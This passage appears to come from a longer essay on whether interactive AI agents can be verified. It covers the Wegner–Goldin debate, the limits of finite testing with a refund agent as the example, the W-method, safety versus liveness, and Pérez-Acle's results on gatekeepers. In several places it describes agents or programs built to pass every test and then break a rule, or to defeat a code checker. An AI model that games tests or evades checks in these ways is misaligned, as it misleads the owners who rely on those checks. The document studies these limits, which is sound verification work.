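Wegner and Goldin reply that their critics have misunderstood which thesis they reject. In *The Church-Turing Thesis: Breaking the Myth* (2005) and *Refuting the Strong Church-Turing Thesis* (2008), they accept the thesis that Church and Turing proposed but reject what they call the strong thesis, that Turing machines capture all computation. In their view, Turing never intended the strong version, and later computer scientists wrongly came to treat the two theses as equivalent.

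As evidence, they cite the "choice machines" that Turing mentioned in 1936, which sometimes have to stop until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice. Fortnow replied that Turing's own footnote shows how an ordinary machine can simulate one. A commenter objected that the footnote covers only the special case of a machine searching for all the provable formulas of a logical system. The objection has some force. In that case, an ordinary machine can try every possible sequence of choices, and it doesn't matter which one an operator would have picked. But trying every sequence doesn't reveal which one a particular operator will choose.

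The disagreement over whether anybody believed the strong thesis is partly about what textbooks say. Wegner and Goldin blamed theorists of the 1960s, including the logician Martin Davis, for assuming that Turing machines completely express computer problem solving. Aaronson says nobody ever claimed that a Turing machine could deal with the outside world without suitable attachments. Late in the discussion on Fortnow's blog, somebody suggested as a compromise that when teachers say what can model every kind of computation, they should name extended Turing machines, including interactive ones, alongside the original. Macneil, who had defended Wegner throughout, accepted this at once.

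If "computation" includes holding a conversation, the strong thesis is false, because a machine that gets all its input at the start cannot hold one. Goldin and Wegner are entitled to use the word that way. But they also wrote in 2002 that interactive agents can "solve a larger set of computational problems", which sounds like the claim that Prasse and Rittgen had refuted. Goldin and Wegner's example was driving home from work, which adds to the set of solvable problems only if the problem includes being on the road while solving it.

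They also proposed measuring power by what an observer can distinguish. On this measure, one observation is enough to determine how an ordinary Turing machine behaves on a given input, while an interactive machine may require a long sequence of observations. For example, one refund program might keep a running total while another discards each customer's record immediately. Both pay the first $60, so only a second request reveals the difference. This matters a great deal for testing agents, but each program still computes an ordinary function of its history.

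Ammon is more sympathetic to Wegner's thesis. He proves that no Turing machine can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every number. Suppose a machine lists such functions as *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, and define *g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1. Then *g* is computable but differs from every function on the list. Ammon suggests that this can serve as a mathematical proof of Wegner's thesis, since somebody can always add a program to the internet that a given formal description of the internet left out. The theorem is correct, but a Turing machine can run each added program, even though no fixed list can include every program that somebody might add later. Ammon writes that his work does not refute Church or Turing.

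### An infinite chain of simple machines

Cockshott and Michaelson had set out what would change their minds. A new kind of machine would at least have to settle some problem that Turing machines can only half settle, such as the halting problem. A Turing machine can run a program and report if it stops, but it may have no answer while the program is still running. Cockshott and Michaelson also required that the new machine could be built, at least in principle, without an actual infinity of parts or steps.

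The 2012 proof by Wegner and colleagues appears to meet the first demand. Its theorem is that interaction machines can accept any language, meaning any set of finite words. Programs are finite texts, so the set of all programs that never halt is one such language, and no Turing machine can accept exactly its words.

The proof uses finite automata, which are simpler than Turing machines because they have a fixed number of states and no tape. For any language *L*, we build a row of automata, one for each word in *L*. Each automaton accepts its own word and passes any other word to the next one. A word in *L* therefore travels along the row until it reaches the automaton that accepts it.

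Each automaton is easy to build, but somebody has to decide which ones belong in the row. To recognise the programs that never halt, the row must contain an automaton for every such program and none for the others. Choosing them correctly requires solving the halting problem first. Wegner and colleagues admit this in a remark after the proof, calling it "not effectively constructive but existential", meaning that the right row exists mathematically but they have no method for producing it.

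They also write that the row does not get its power from uncomputable information, as a Turing machine with an oracle does. This can't be right. If an ordinary program could print the descriptions of the automata one after another, a Turing machine could run that program, try the input word on each automaton as its description appeared, and accept whatever the row accepts. So if a row accepts a language that no Turing machine can, no program can generate that row. The uncomputable information lies in the choice of automata. An infinite printed list of the programs that never halt would be just as powerful without any interaction.

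A Turing machine's tape is also unlimited, but a computation that halts uses only a finite part of it, and the unused squares are blank. The row has infinitely many answers built into it, yet it can only confirm that a word is in *L*. If *L* is infinite, a word outside *L* passes from neighbour to neighbour forever without ever producing a rejection. Getting both answers would take a second row for all the words outside *L*.

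The proof contains oddly little interaction. The infinite row of machines receives one word at the start, passes it in one direction and gets no further messages from outside. Wegner and colleagues say they chose this restricted form for simplicity. But Wegner (1997) had classed distributed computation without outside input as algorithmic, and a row of machines working on one initial word looks very much like that.

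### The program and its surroundings

If someone tosses a fair coin forever and calls out the results to the echo machine, then with probability 1 the machine will print an infinite sequence that no Turing machine could print by itself. This is because Turing machines can be listed, so the sequences they print can be listed too, and the coin has probability zero of matching any sequence on the list. Wegner was therefore right that the complete record of an interactive system need not be the output of any algorithm. But all the unpredictability came from the coin, since the echo machine only repeated the results.

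Cockshott and Michaelson concede this much to Wegner and quantify it. They measure the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a computer has a blank disk and a start-up chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits, or 64 kilobytes. If the program on the chip never reads any input, everything it ever writes to the disk or sends out contains at most 2¹⁹ + 1 bits of information. The extra bit records whether the blank disk began as all zeros or all ones. The machine could fill an enormous disk with digits of pi, but the chip could regenerate all of them.

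Once the computer can read a keyboard or a network, the limit no longer holds. If *K*(*s*) stands for the length of the shortest program that prints *s*, then for a deterministic program,

*K*(outputs) ≤ *K*(program) + *K*(inputs) + a small constant.

The echo machine's program is tiny, so nearly all the information in its output has to come from its input. A connected machine can pass on information its makers never had, whereas an isolated one can only derive results from what they put into it. Cockshott and Michaelson allow that Wegner's distinction has "some practical validity" insofar as it parallels this difference.

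More elaborate models give the same result. Jiří Wiedermann and Jan van Leeuwen found that interactivity alone does not break the Turing limit. Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022) explain in *Modelling interactive computing systems* that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's stronger machines use an "advice" function to bring in outside information, which may be uncomputable. An anonymous commenter on Fortnow's blog reached a similar conclusion about the self-driving car. If an algorithm could generate everything the car's sensors receive, and the signals arrive in discrete steps, then a Turing machine can represent the whole drive. If no algorithm could generate those signals, the car is like a Turing machine with an oracle.

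Goldin and Wegner describe the environment as uncomputable, mainly because it contains people. No transcript could show whether they are right, because for any finite record of what customers wrote, however long, there is a Turing machine whose program contains the record and prints it. The record would look the same whether or not an algorithm governed the customers' behavior.

A tester does not need to settle it either. Perhaps some algorithm would produce every message that the shop's customers will send next year, but the owner doesn't have it, and the customers need not follow any algorithm that the tester has. The refund agent, however, follows an algorithm that somebody could in principle write out in full. Its code and weights, together with the random numbers and everything that its tools return, determine its reply to any history the customers could create. Cockshott and Michaelson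 can accept this, and so can Goldin and Wegner, who describe a database's answer to a single query as algorithmic.

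## What can finitely many tests establish about a system with memory?

The refund agent may compute an ordinary function of its history, but its owner still has to find out which function. Testing can't fully settle this even for a program with no memory. Suppose a program is meant to double whole numbers, and it passes a test on every number from 1 to 10,000. It may still contain a line that returns 0 for 10,001.

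It doesn't even need a special line. The formula

*g*(*n*) = 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)

doubles 1, 2 and 3 correctly, because one of the brackets is then zero, but it turns 4 into 14. Trying more numbers would rule this formula out, but a longer formula with a bracket for each tested number would pass again. Programs like these take one input, return one output and stop, so Wegner would have called them algorithms. The limit on testing therefore doesn't depend on his claim that interactive systems can do more than Turing machines.

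In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) described a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such integers, or about 18 quadrillion. Each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, yet its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra famously concluded that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never prove that there are none.

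Dijkstra's "never" is too strong if taken literally. If a deterministic program has no memory and only ten possible inputs, passing a test on each input proves it correct. Dijkstra was writing about mechanisms too large to test exhaustively, and about testers who treat them as black boxes. He proposed reasoning about their internal structure instead.

### Ten messages and twenty turns

Testing each input once is not enough for a system with memory, because its response may depend on earlier inputs. Even if the refund agent's customers can send only ten different messages, there are 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 messages, and the agent may respond differently to each. Running them all at a million sequences per second would take about three million years, and the owner would still not know how the agent responds to a twenty-first message.

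A cheap trick defeats any finite suite. Suppose the longest test in the suite has *L* turns. Take an agent that respects the refund cap and add a counter, so that it follows this rule:

up to turn *L*, respect the cap; from turn *L* + 1 on, pay whatever the customer asks.

This agent passes every test and can break the cap one turn later. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use the same argument to show that no finite suite can catch every faulty machine. Their machines are finite automata with outputs, so the argument doesn't require a Turing machine, and counting to a million takes only 20 bits of memory.

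Hardly anyone would build such an agent on purpose, but ordinary faults can have the same form. An agent that keeps only the last 50 messages will lose its record of a refund after 50 more messages, and no test of 40 messages will reveal this.

If the agent is deterministic and passes a test of every sequence of up to *L* turns, it will respect the cap for *L* turns. With ten possible messages and *L* = 6, this would take a million tests. The shop could then end every conversation after *L* turns and wipe the agent's memory of the customer, although the customer could come back and start again from zero. To conclude anything about longer histories, the owner needs to know something about the agent that isn't in the transcripts.

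### Moore's sealed boxes

The number of states is one such piece of knowledge. In 1956 Edward Moore published a set of thought experiments on sequential machines, now usually called finite state machines. An experimenter feeds inputs to a machine in a sealed box, watches the outputs, and tries to work out what is inside. Moore proved that no experiment can single out one machine from all the others, because some machine that behaves differently on other inputs would have given the same outputs.

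Finitely many tests are enough if the tester knows a limit on the number of states. Moore also proved that if two states of an *n*-state machine behave differently, some sequence of at most *n* − 1 inputs produces different outputs from them. Suppose a tester has a specification with *n* states and a box with at most *m* states. The tester can treat them as one machine with at most *n* + *m* states. If the two starting states behave differently, their outputs will differ on some sequence of at most *n* + *m* − 1 inputs. So the tester can catch any fault by trying every sequence of that length, restarting the box each time.

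Such a suite is complete for machines with at most *m* states, meaning that every faulty machine in that class fails at least one test. Even if the specification has four states, the box has at most four and there are only ten possible inputs, the tester needs all 10⁷ sequences of seven inputs. Vaandrager and Melse write that Moore was not looking for a practical method and knew how quickly the numbers grow.

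M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently developed what is now called the W-method, which makes complete suites much smaller. For the same four states and ten inputs, it needs at most 160 tests.

### The W-method on a small refund agent

Suppose the shop refunds only in steps of $50, and a customer can either request a $50 refund (R) or ask a question (Q). The specification has three states, for customers who have received $0, $50 or $100. In the first two, the agent pays on R and moves to the next state. At $100, it refuses R and stays in that state. In every state, it answers Q without changing the total.

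The tester goes through these steps:

1. Find a route to every state. Here the routes are to do nothing, to send R, and to send RR.
2. Find inputs that tell the states apart. Here RR is enough, because the agent will pay twice from $0, pay once and then refuse from $50, and refuse twice from $100. Chow called such a set of sequences *W*, the characterization set. Larger machines usually need several sequences.
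3. Estimate *m*, the largest number of states the real agent might have. Assume for now that it has at most three.
4. Go to each state, try each input once, and then send RR to find out which state the agent has reached. Reset the agent after every test.

After we drop the tests that are only the beginning of a longer one, four remain:

| Test | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| QRR | answer, pay, pay |
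| RQRR | pay, answer, pay, refuse |
| RRQRR | pay, pay, answer, refuse, refuse |
| RRRRR | pay, pay, refuse, refuse, refuse |

If an agent forgot its refunds whenever somebody asked a question, it would fail the RQRR test by paying three times.

Four tests are enough here to rule out a fault in any conversation, even one of a million turns. The agent reacts to RR in three different ways, so it has at least three states, and by assumption it has no more. Its reaction to RR therefore identifies its state. There are only six combinations of state and input, and the tests have checked the reply and the next state for each.

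Now suppose the agent has a fourth state. When a customer who has already received $100 asks a question, the agent moves to this new state, where it still refuses refunds. If the customer immediately asks another question, the agent returns to the $0 state. This agent passes all four tests, but after RRQQ it will pay another $50, for a total of $150.

To allow for a fourth state, the tester tries every pair of inputs after each route, instead of just one input at a time. This gives eight tests, including RRQQRR, which catches the fault. In this example, each further state doubles the number of tests.

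### The cost of extra states

The general recipe is a route to a state, followed by up to *m* − *n* + 1 arbitrary inputs, followed by a sequence from *W*. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, give it in this form. There are *n* routes, *W* never needs more than *n* − 1 sequences, and with *k* possible inputs there are *k*ᵐ⁻ⁿ⁺¹ ways to fill a middle section of full length. The usual upper limit on the number of tests is therefore

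*n*² · *k*ᵐ⁻ⁿ⁺¹.

For *n* = 4 and *k* = 10, this gives

*m* = 4: 16 × 10 = 160 tests

*m* = 10: 16 × 10⁷ = 160 million tests.

We can check this by counting the shorter middle sections too. For *m* = 4 there are 11 of them, including the empty one, so the suite has at most 4 × 11 × 3 = 132 tests. For *m* = 10 the same count gives about 133 million tests, and both totals are within the limit. At one test per second, 160 million tests would take about five years.

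The method can find real errors when the machines are small. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, applied it by hand to three designs, assuming that the correct version of each had no extra states. He was checking designs before anyone built them, so his unknown machine was the correct design, but the mathematics is the same. A graphics command language with 7 states and 18 inputs took about 400 tests, against an upper limit of 882, and he found eight errors. In a module of a process control system, with 5 states and 4 inputs, 48 tests led him to a "very subtle sequencing error" that a suite covering every transition, or even every pair of consecutive transitions, could have missed.

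Chow's third design, for telephone switching, had 23 states plus seven yes-or-no variables that affected what happened next. If every combination of those variables could occur, the true number of states would be 23 × 2⁷ = 2,944. He split the design into two modules and simplified the larger one to 11 states and 5 inputs, which took 135 tests. Vaandrager and Melse point out that every added yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so testers of a black box usually have no sensible way to keep *m* small.

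No testing method can avoid the exponential growth, as Moore's example of a combination lock shows. The lock opens only after the right inputs in the right order. Six extra states are enough to hide a seven-message code in the refund agent, after which it pays any amount. With ten possible messages, there are ten million possible codes. For each code there is a faulty agent that reacts only to that code, so a complete suite has to include every code somewhere.

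Testers can, however, replace the limit on the number of states with a different assumption. Vaandrager and Melse assume that every state of the real machine is within a few inputs of a state on one of the tester's routes, which allows the machine to have many extra states. They prove that the W-method and several related methods already catch every fault under this assumption, but that three other well-known methods can miss some.

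We derived the eight refund tests for agents with at most four states, but they also catch every faulty agent whose states all lie within one message of the three routes. Such an agent can have up to seven states. The assumption that all states lie this close to the routes is often more believable than a guess at *m*, since many bugs probably lie just off the normal path. It doesn't help against the counter, because an agent that misbehaves after 30 turns has states 30 messages deep.

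### Does a language-model agent meet the assumptions?

All these methods need a way to return the machine to its starting state. In *An Improved Conformance Testing Method*, Dorofeeva, El-Fakih and Yevtushenko list a reliable reset among their assumptions. They describe the choice of *m* as an intuitive guess based on the specification, the kind of system and its internal structure. A test environment for an agent can often provide the reset if it restores the agent's notes and customer records as well as the conversation.

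Determinism is harder to get, because language models' output is usually partly random. If the owner can fix the random numbers, the tests are repeatable, but they cover only the agent's behavior with those numbers. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to non-deterministic automata, which can take several paths on the same input. In their setting, a test determines whether any possible path accepts the input. But one run of an agent shows only one path, so a tester who never sees a bad reply can't tell whether it is impossible or just rare.

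The agent has finitely many states because the computer's memory is finite, but that number is too large to be useful as a value of *m*. Suppose a model can read 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time and has a vocabulary of 100,000 different tokens. There are then 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible full-length texts, not counting the contents of the shop's database. Many of these texts must lead to the same behaviour, so a much smaller machine might behave exactly like the agent, but nobody can determine its size from transcripts alone. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box, which is nearly total for a language model.

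Free text also makes *k* enormous. For large systems, Chow advised treating a group of related inputs as one abstract input. The owner could count every polite refund request as one message and every angry one as another. The guarantee would then depend on the agent treating all polite requests alike, which is doubtful for a language model. Replacing the text box with ten buttons would reduce *k* to ten without that assumption, but it would also remove most of the reason for using a language model.

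The W-method also compares the agent with a machine that has one correct reply to every input, whereas the refund cap only rules out certain histories. An agent can greet customers in many different ways and still respect the cap. To check a rule like this, we can pair each state of the agent with a state of a small monitor that detects violations. If the monitor has *n* states and the agent has *m*, there are *nm* pairs, so if a violation is possible, one can occur within *nm* inputs. With *k* possible inputs at each step, trying every sequence of that length takes *k*ⁿᵐ tests, or 10¹⁶ for *n* = *m* = 4 and *k* = 10. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) compares existing methods with this figure and finds that they need far fewer tests in most practical examples, but may need even more in the worst case.

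So the agent as a whole meets only the reset assumption, at best. The separate code that blocks refunds above the cap comes much closer to meeting the assumptions, since it is deterministic and its input is just a customer and an amount. But a total counted in cents has 10,001 possible values between $0 and $100. With 10,000 possible refund amounts, that makes about 100 million combinations for a single customer, so reading the code is easier than testing them all. Chow excluded counters that influence the order of operations for a similar reason.

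### Machines that agree on every finite history

A deterministic agent's replies to all finite histories determine everything it will ever do. A finite test suite covers only some of those histories, but the replies to the rest are the only facts it misses. Dina Goldin and her co-authors showed that if a machine is nondeterministic, even its possible replies to all finite histories may not determine its behavior.

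They worked with Goldin's persistent Turing machines, which have an input tape, an output tape and a work tape that keeps its contents from one turn to the next. *The Turing machine model extended with interaction* (Erkens) describes one of their examples, an answering machine. After "record hello" and "record Bob", "play" returns both words, and "erase" empties the work tape. *Persistent Turing Machines as a Model of Interactive Computation* (Goldin, 2000) presents the model as a natural one for single-user databases and intelligent agents.

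In this theory, two persistent Turing machines are equivalent if they can produce the same infinite streams of inputs and outputs. A tester sees only the beginning of a stream, so weaker kinds of equivalence are useful too. Two machines are *t*-equivalent if they can produce the same beginnings of up to *t* turns. A machine that prints "ok" five times and then "stop" forever is 5-equivalent, but not 6-equivalent, to one that prints "ok" six times before switching to "stop". The example works with any two consecutive numbers in place of five and six, so longer tests can always reveal new differences, as with the refund agent's counter.

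Two machines can be *t*-equivalent for every *t* without being fully equivalent. Goldin and her co-authors proved this, first in a workshop paper presented in 2001, *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2002), and then in a 2004 journal article with the same title.

Two simple machines show how this can happen. Machine A starts by choosing a whole number of any size and writing it on its work tape. It then prints "ok" that many times and "stop" for ever after. Machine B can do the same, but it can also print "ok" for ever.

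Suppose a tester has seen a million "ok"s in a row. B may have chosen to go on for ever, or A may have chosen two million. The two machines can produce exactly the same finite histories, but only B can produce an endless stream of "ok"s. Even somebody who knew all of those finite histories, which is far more than any test suite contains, could not tell which machine was which.

Statistics would give only weak evidence for telling A and B apart. If B chose "for ever" in one run out of ten, about a tenth of its runs would still be going after a million turns, but the same could be true of A if it chose numbers above a million just as often.

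Whether this matters depends on the rule the agent has to obey. The refund cap is a safety property, so any violation shows up in a finite history. Machines with the same finite histories therefore either all respect the cap or all have some way of breaking it. Suppose instead that the owner requires the agent to stop saying "please wait" at some point and pass the customer to a person. Computer scientists call this a liveness property, which means that something good must eventually happen. No finite history violates the rule, because the handover might still come. If "ok" is the "please wait" message and "stop" is the handover, A satisfies the rule whenever it replies at all, while B might not. Finite tests can't reveal this difference. The owner can avoid the problem by requiring a handover within ten turns, which makes the rule a safety property.

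### Choices without a limit

The example works only because A can choose among infinitely many numbers in a single turn. Computer scientists call this unbounded nondeterminism. Goldin and her co-authors attribute the gap to it.

Suppose instead that A has only finitely many options in each turn, but can still print "ok" any finite number of times. Then at least one of its first options must allow arbitrarily long runs of "ok", because if each option had a longest run, the longest of these would be a limit for the whole machine. Once A takes an option without a limit, the same argument applies to its next turn and every later turn. By always taking such an option, A can print "ok" for ever, like B. For example, a machine that tosses a coin before every reply and stops at the first tails can print "ok" any finite number of times. It could also toss heads for ever, although the probability of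 that is zero.

A Turing machine has only finitely many options at each step, but it can choose among infinitely many numbers in one turn because a turn can contain any number of steps. Before its first reply, A can toss a coin until it gets tails and use the count of heads as its number. If it never tosses tails, it never replies. In the theory, this counts as a special "no output" result, which is different from an endless stream of "ok"s, so A and B remain distinct. Erkens points out that treating a whole turn as one step hides the internal computation and so makes infinitely many outcomes possible.

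*Reactive Turing machines* (Baeten, Luttik and van Tilburg, 2013) uses a model in which internal steps remain visible. Each machine has a fixed limit on the number of possible next steps from any point.

A language-model agent is closer to this second kind of machine if its replies have a maximum length. It picks each token from a finite vocabulary, so the number of possible replies is then huge but finite. If its tools also have only finitely many possible results each turn, the agent's finite histories determine its infinite ones. But a tester would still need to know all the finite histories.

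For machines without memory, the whole hierarchy collapses. Goldin and her co-authors call a persistent Turing machine amnesic if it ignores what earlier turns left on its work tape. Such a machine has the same options on every turn. If two amnesic machines can give the same replies to each individual input, they can produce the same streams of any length, including infinite ones. Longer tests therefore add nothing, though there may still be too many individual inputs to try, as with Dijkstra's multiplier.

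The shop's owner could use this by wiping the agent's memory after every conversation. No test would then need to cover both March and May, because the agent would treat the returning customer as a new one. But the agent would have no record of the $60 it paid in March, so something outside it would have to keep the total.

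## Can a proof settle what testing cannot?

If something outside the agent has to keep the running total, it can be a short program whose code the owner can read. The owner can then try to prove from the code that the program obeys the rule, which no number of transcripts could establish. But Wegner thought it "generally impossible" to prove type-2 correctness, the absence of incorrect behaviour, for an interactive system.

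### Safety and liveness

How much a transcript can settle without a proof depends on the kind of requirement. Call a complete interaction history, which may go on for ever, a run. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definitions in 1985:

- A requirement is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- A requirement is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the requirement.

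The refund cap is a safety property, and the requirement that the agent eventually hand over to a person is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every requirement on runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

A finite record of one run can show that the agent broke the cap, but not that it will keep to the cap for the rest of the run. A record can also show that the handover happened, but not that it never will. In a conversation without end, a finite record can't show whether every question eventually gets an answer, because a question still waiting may be answered later, and the next question may never be.

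These statements describe a single run, but the shop's owner wants to know about every run, including those with customers who haven't written yet.

### One induction for every customer

Here is a refund tool for one customer. *S* is the total it has paid so far, and it starts at 0.

If a request for *a* dollars has *a* > 0 and *S* + *a* ≤ 100, add *a* to *S* and pay *a*. Otherwise, refuse the request.

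We want to show that *S* never exceeds 100, whatever the customer asks for and however often. We write *S*ₜ for the total after *t* requests.

1. Before the first request, *S*₀ = 0, which is at most 100.
2. Suppose that *S*ₜ ≤ 100, and that the next request is for *a* dollars. If the tool pays, then it has just checked that *S*ₜ + *a* ≤ 100, so *S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ + *a* ≤ 100. If it refuses, then *S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ≤ 100.

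Whether the tool pays or refuses, the total stays within the cap after one request, then after two, and so on by induction. The proof covers the customer who asks for $60 in March and $60 in May, as well as one who sends a request every second for a thousand years.

The proof also covers uncountably many infinite streams of requests without listing any of them, because its second step works for whichever request comes next. Proofs like this are common in mathematics. Euclid, for example, proved that the angles of any triangle add up to two right angles, and there are uncountably many triangles.

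Without the condition *a* > 0, a customer could request a refund of −$500. The tool would lower *S* to −500, and if the payment system ignored negative payments, the customer could then collect $600. The arithmetic about *S* would still be correct, but *S* would no longer equal the amount the shop had paid, and a proof about the code protects the owner only as long as the two are equal.

So Wegner's argument fails at its last step. He and Goldin were right that if every distinct observation of a system counts as a property, there are more properties than theorems, and some true properties have no proof. This doesn't establish which properties lack one. Most of them have no finite description, so nobody could write them into a specification. But the refund cap takes one line to write down and a few more to prove. Similarly, Gödel's theorem implies that any given set of axioms leaves some truths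 about whole numbers unprovable, but we can still prove that 2 + 2 = 4.

Engineers have done this for much larger interactive systems. Operating systems were among Wegner's own examples. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its formal specification whatever the programs running on it request. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code worked correctly.

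The Linux kernel automates this kind of check. Users can load small extensions, called eBPF programs, which the kernel runs whenever a certain event occurs, such as the arrival of a network packet. A verifier first examines the code and, according to Pérez-Acle (2026) in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, accepts only programs it can prove safe. It also rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite in a form it can handle.

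### A puzzle followed by a forbidden payment

Sound impossibility results about proving programs correct start from Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program *D* could always tell whether a given program stops when run on its own text. We could then write a program *G* that runs *D* on whatever text it receives. If *D* outputs "stops", *G* loops forever, and if *D* outputs "never stops", *G* stops. When *G* is run on its own text, *D*'s output about *G* is wrong in either case, so *D* can't exist.

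The refund cap inherits this problem. Take any program *M* with an input *w*, and build a new program:

Run *M* on *w* without paying anybody. If *M* stops, pay the customer $101.

The new program breaks the cap exactly when *M* stops on *w*. A method that could decide for every program whether it obeys the cap would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle uses the same construction and credits it to Alfonseca and colleagues' 2021 paper on containing superintelligence.

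Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this from the refund cap to almost any requirement. If a property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text reads, and some programs have it while others lack it, no method can decide it for all programs. Suppose a program that runs for ever and produces nothing has the property, and let *q* be a program that lacks it. Build a program that runs *M* on *w* without producing output and, if *M* stops, behaves like *q*. This new program has the property exactly when *M* never stops, so deciding the property would decide whether *M* stops. If the program that produces nothing lacks the property, the same argument works with a *q* that has it. Rice's theorem concerns the functions that programs compute, and Pérez-Acle proves a counterpart for visible actions such as payments.

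None of these programs needs to receive a message while it runs. They are ordinary algorithms in Wegner's sense, so interaction can't be the source of the difficulty.

### One hard case and every case

Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open in November 2026, holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden action if it finds an exception, so it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps without a violation, as expected, since mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸. A similar program built on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, performed the forbidden action at step 1,001.

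The halting theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't imply that the safety of the Goldbach program is unprovable. Somebody may still prove Goldbach's conjecture, which would also prove the program safe.

A recent example involves the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to an inequality that a computer can test for one whole number after another. Imagine a program that runs these tests and overpays a customer at the first failure. At the start of November 2026, nobody could have certified that the program was safe. Later that month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, made with Anthropic's model Claude and written as millions of lines in the proof-checking language Lean. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the proof the next day, according to Landymore (2026),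 in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The program is now provably safe, although its code has not changed and the halting problem remains unsolvable. People can hardly read the proof, but a computer can check it, which is enough for a certificate.

Wegner's "generally impossible" is therefore true if it means that no method can settle correctness for every interactive system, though that was already true of algorithms, for Turing's reason. If it means that no interactive system can be proved correct, the refund tool and seL4 are counterexamples. The lack of a general method was also no reason for researchers to stop trying to prove programs correct, because they can usually choose to write a program that they know how to prove correct.

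### What a gatekeeper can confirm

The choice is harder when somebody else writes the program. Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who decides, from the code alone, which of them may run. The gatekeeper's rulebook is finite, and each verdict must come with a certificate that a computer can check in finite time. The search for a certificate has no time limit.

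The results differ for three kinds of rule. In the table, "confirm" means that a procedure eventually accepts every program in the group and never accepts one outside it.

| Rule | Can a rulebook confirm all violators? | Can a rulebook confirm all compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program received | No | No |
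| Response: eventually answer every input | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on a fixed number of steps and inputs | Yes | Yes, but slowly |

For safety, the gatekeeper can run a program until it commits a violation, and the number of steps it took is the certificate that the program is unsafe. Confidentiality is harder because a program can leak a secret by ceasing to publish. If one of two runs has published three entries and the other only two, the second run may have stopped or may be about to publish the same third entry. For response, we cannot infer from any finite number of answered inputs that the next one will be answered, and no finite wait shows that an answer will never come.

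A "no" in the table means that any error-free rulebook fails to certify some programs that have the property. Pérez-Acle shows how to build such a program for safety. It searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would perform the forbidden action and the certificate would be wrong. So an error-free rulebook never certifies it, and the program searches forever and does no harm. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code. This argument proves the program safe, assuming that the rulebook has no errors. A second rulebook could include that assumption and certify the program, but it would fail to certify other safe programs.

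A time limit makes every case decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for *T* steps and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and, if the checker finishes early enough, does the opposite of what it predicted. In a simulation with eight checkers, the one that ran each program for the full limit was always right, while the seven faster ones were wrong about the programs built to contradict them at every limit tried.

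Finite memory limits how long a real computer must run before we can rule out misbehavior. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ states, so if it hasn't misbehaved after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and never will misbehave. With only 300 bits, that is about 10⁹⁰ steps. The induction for the refund tool took two steps of reasoning, however long the tool runs. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to checkers that must be right about every program. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be fast.

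Pérez-Acle makes this precise. Let *P* be all the programs that obey the rule, and *O* the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set *A* with

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

which contains everything it must admit and nothing forbidden. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet these obligations exactly when there is such an *A* whose membership a computer can decide. If *O* includes every safe program, there isn't one. But suppose the assistant writes scripts for the shop, in a simple language where the only way to pay anybody is to call the refund tool. The owner can admit every script in that language, since the tool enforces the cap, and turn away everything else.

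Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, each 4 to 24 instructions long, to find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and half of those misbehaved within the first few steps. A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. A test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in total, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical".

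For confidentiality, by contrast, even the longest tests, of 4,096 steps, wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs. These programs all published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run had published more than the other wherever the test stopped.

These figures probably overstate how well testing works. Pérez-Acle excluded programs whose status the analysis could not establish, and programs with very late violations are more likely to be among those excluded. Random instructions are also a poor model of code that an AI system writes for a purpose, and a worse model of code it writes to get past a checker.

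Pérez-Acle explains the limits of the theorems. They don't rule out finite rules, since all three rules have short, exact statements. They cover the worst case, so they don't show that deployed agents will fail or how likely harm is. Gatekeeping can still work, as the eBPF verifier demonstrates.

### Proofs over the weights

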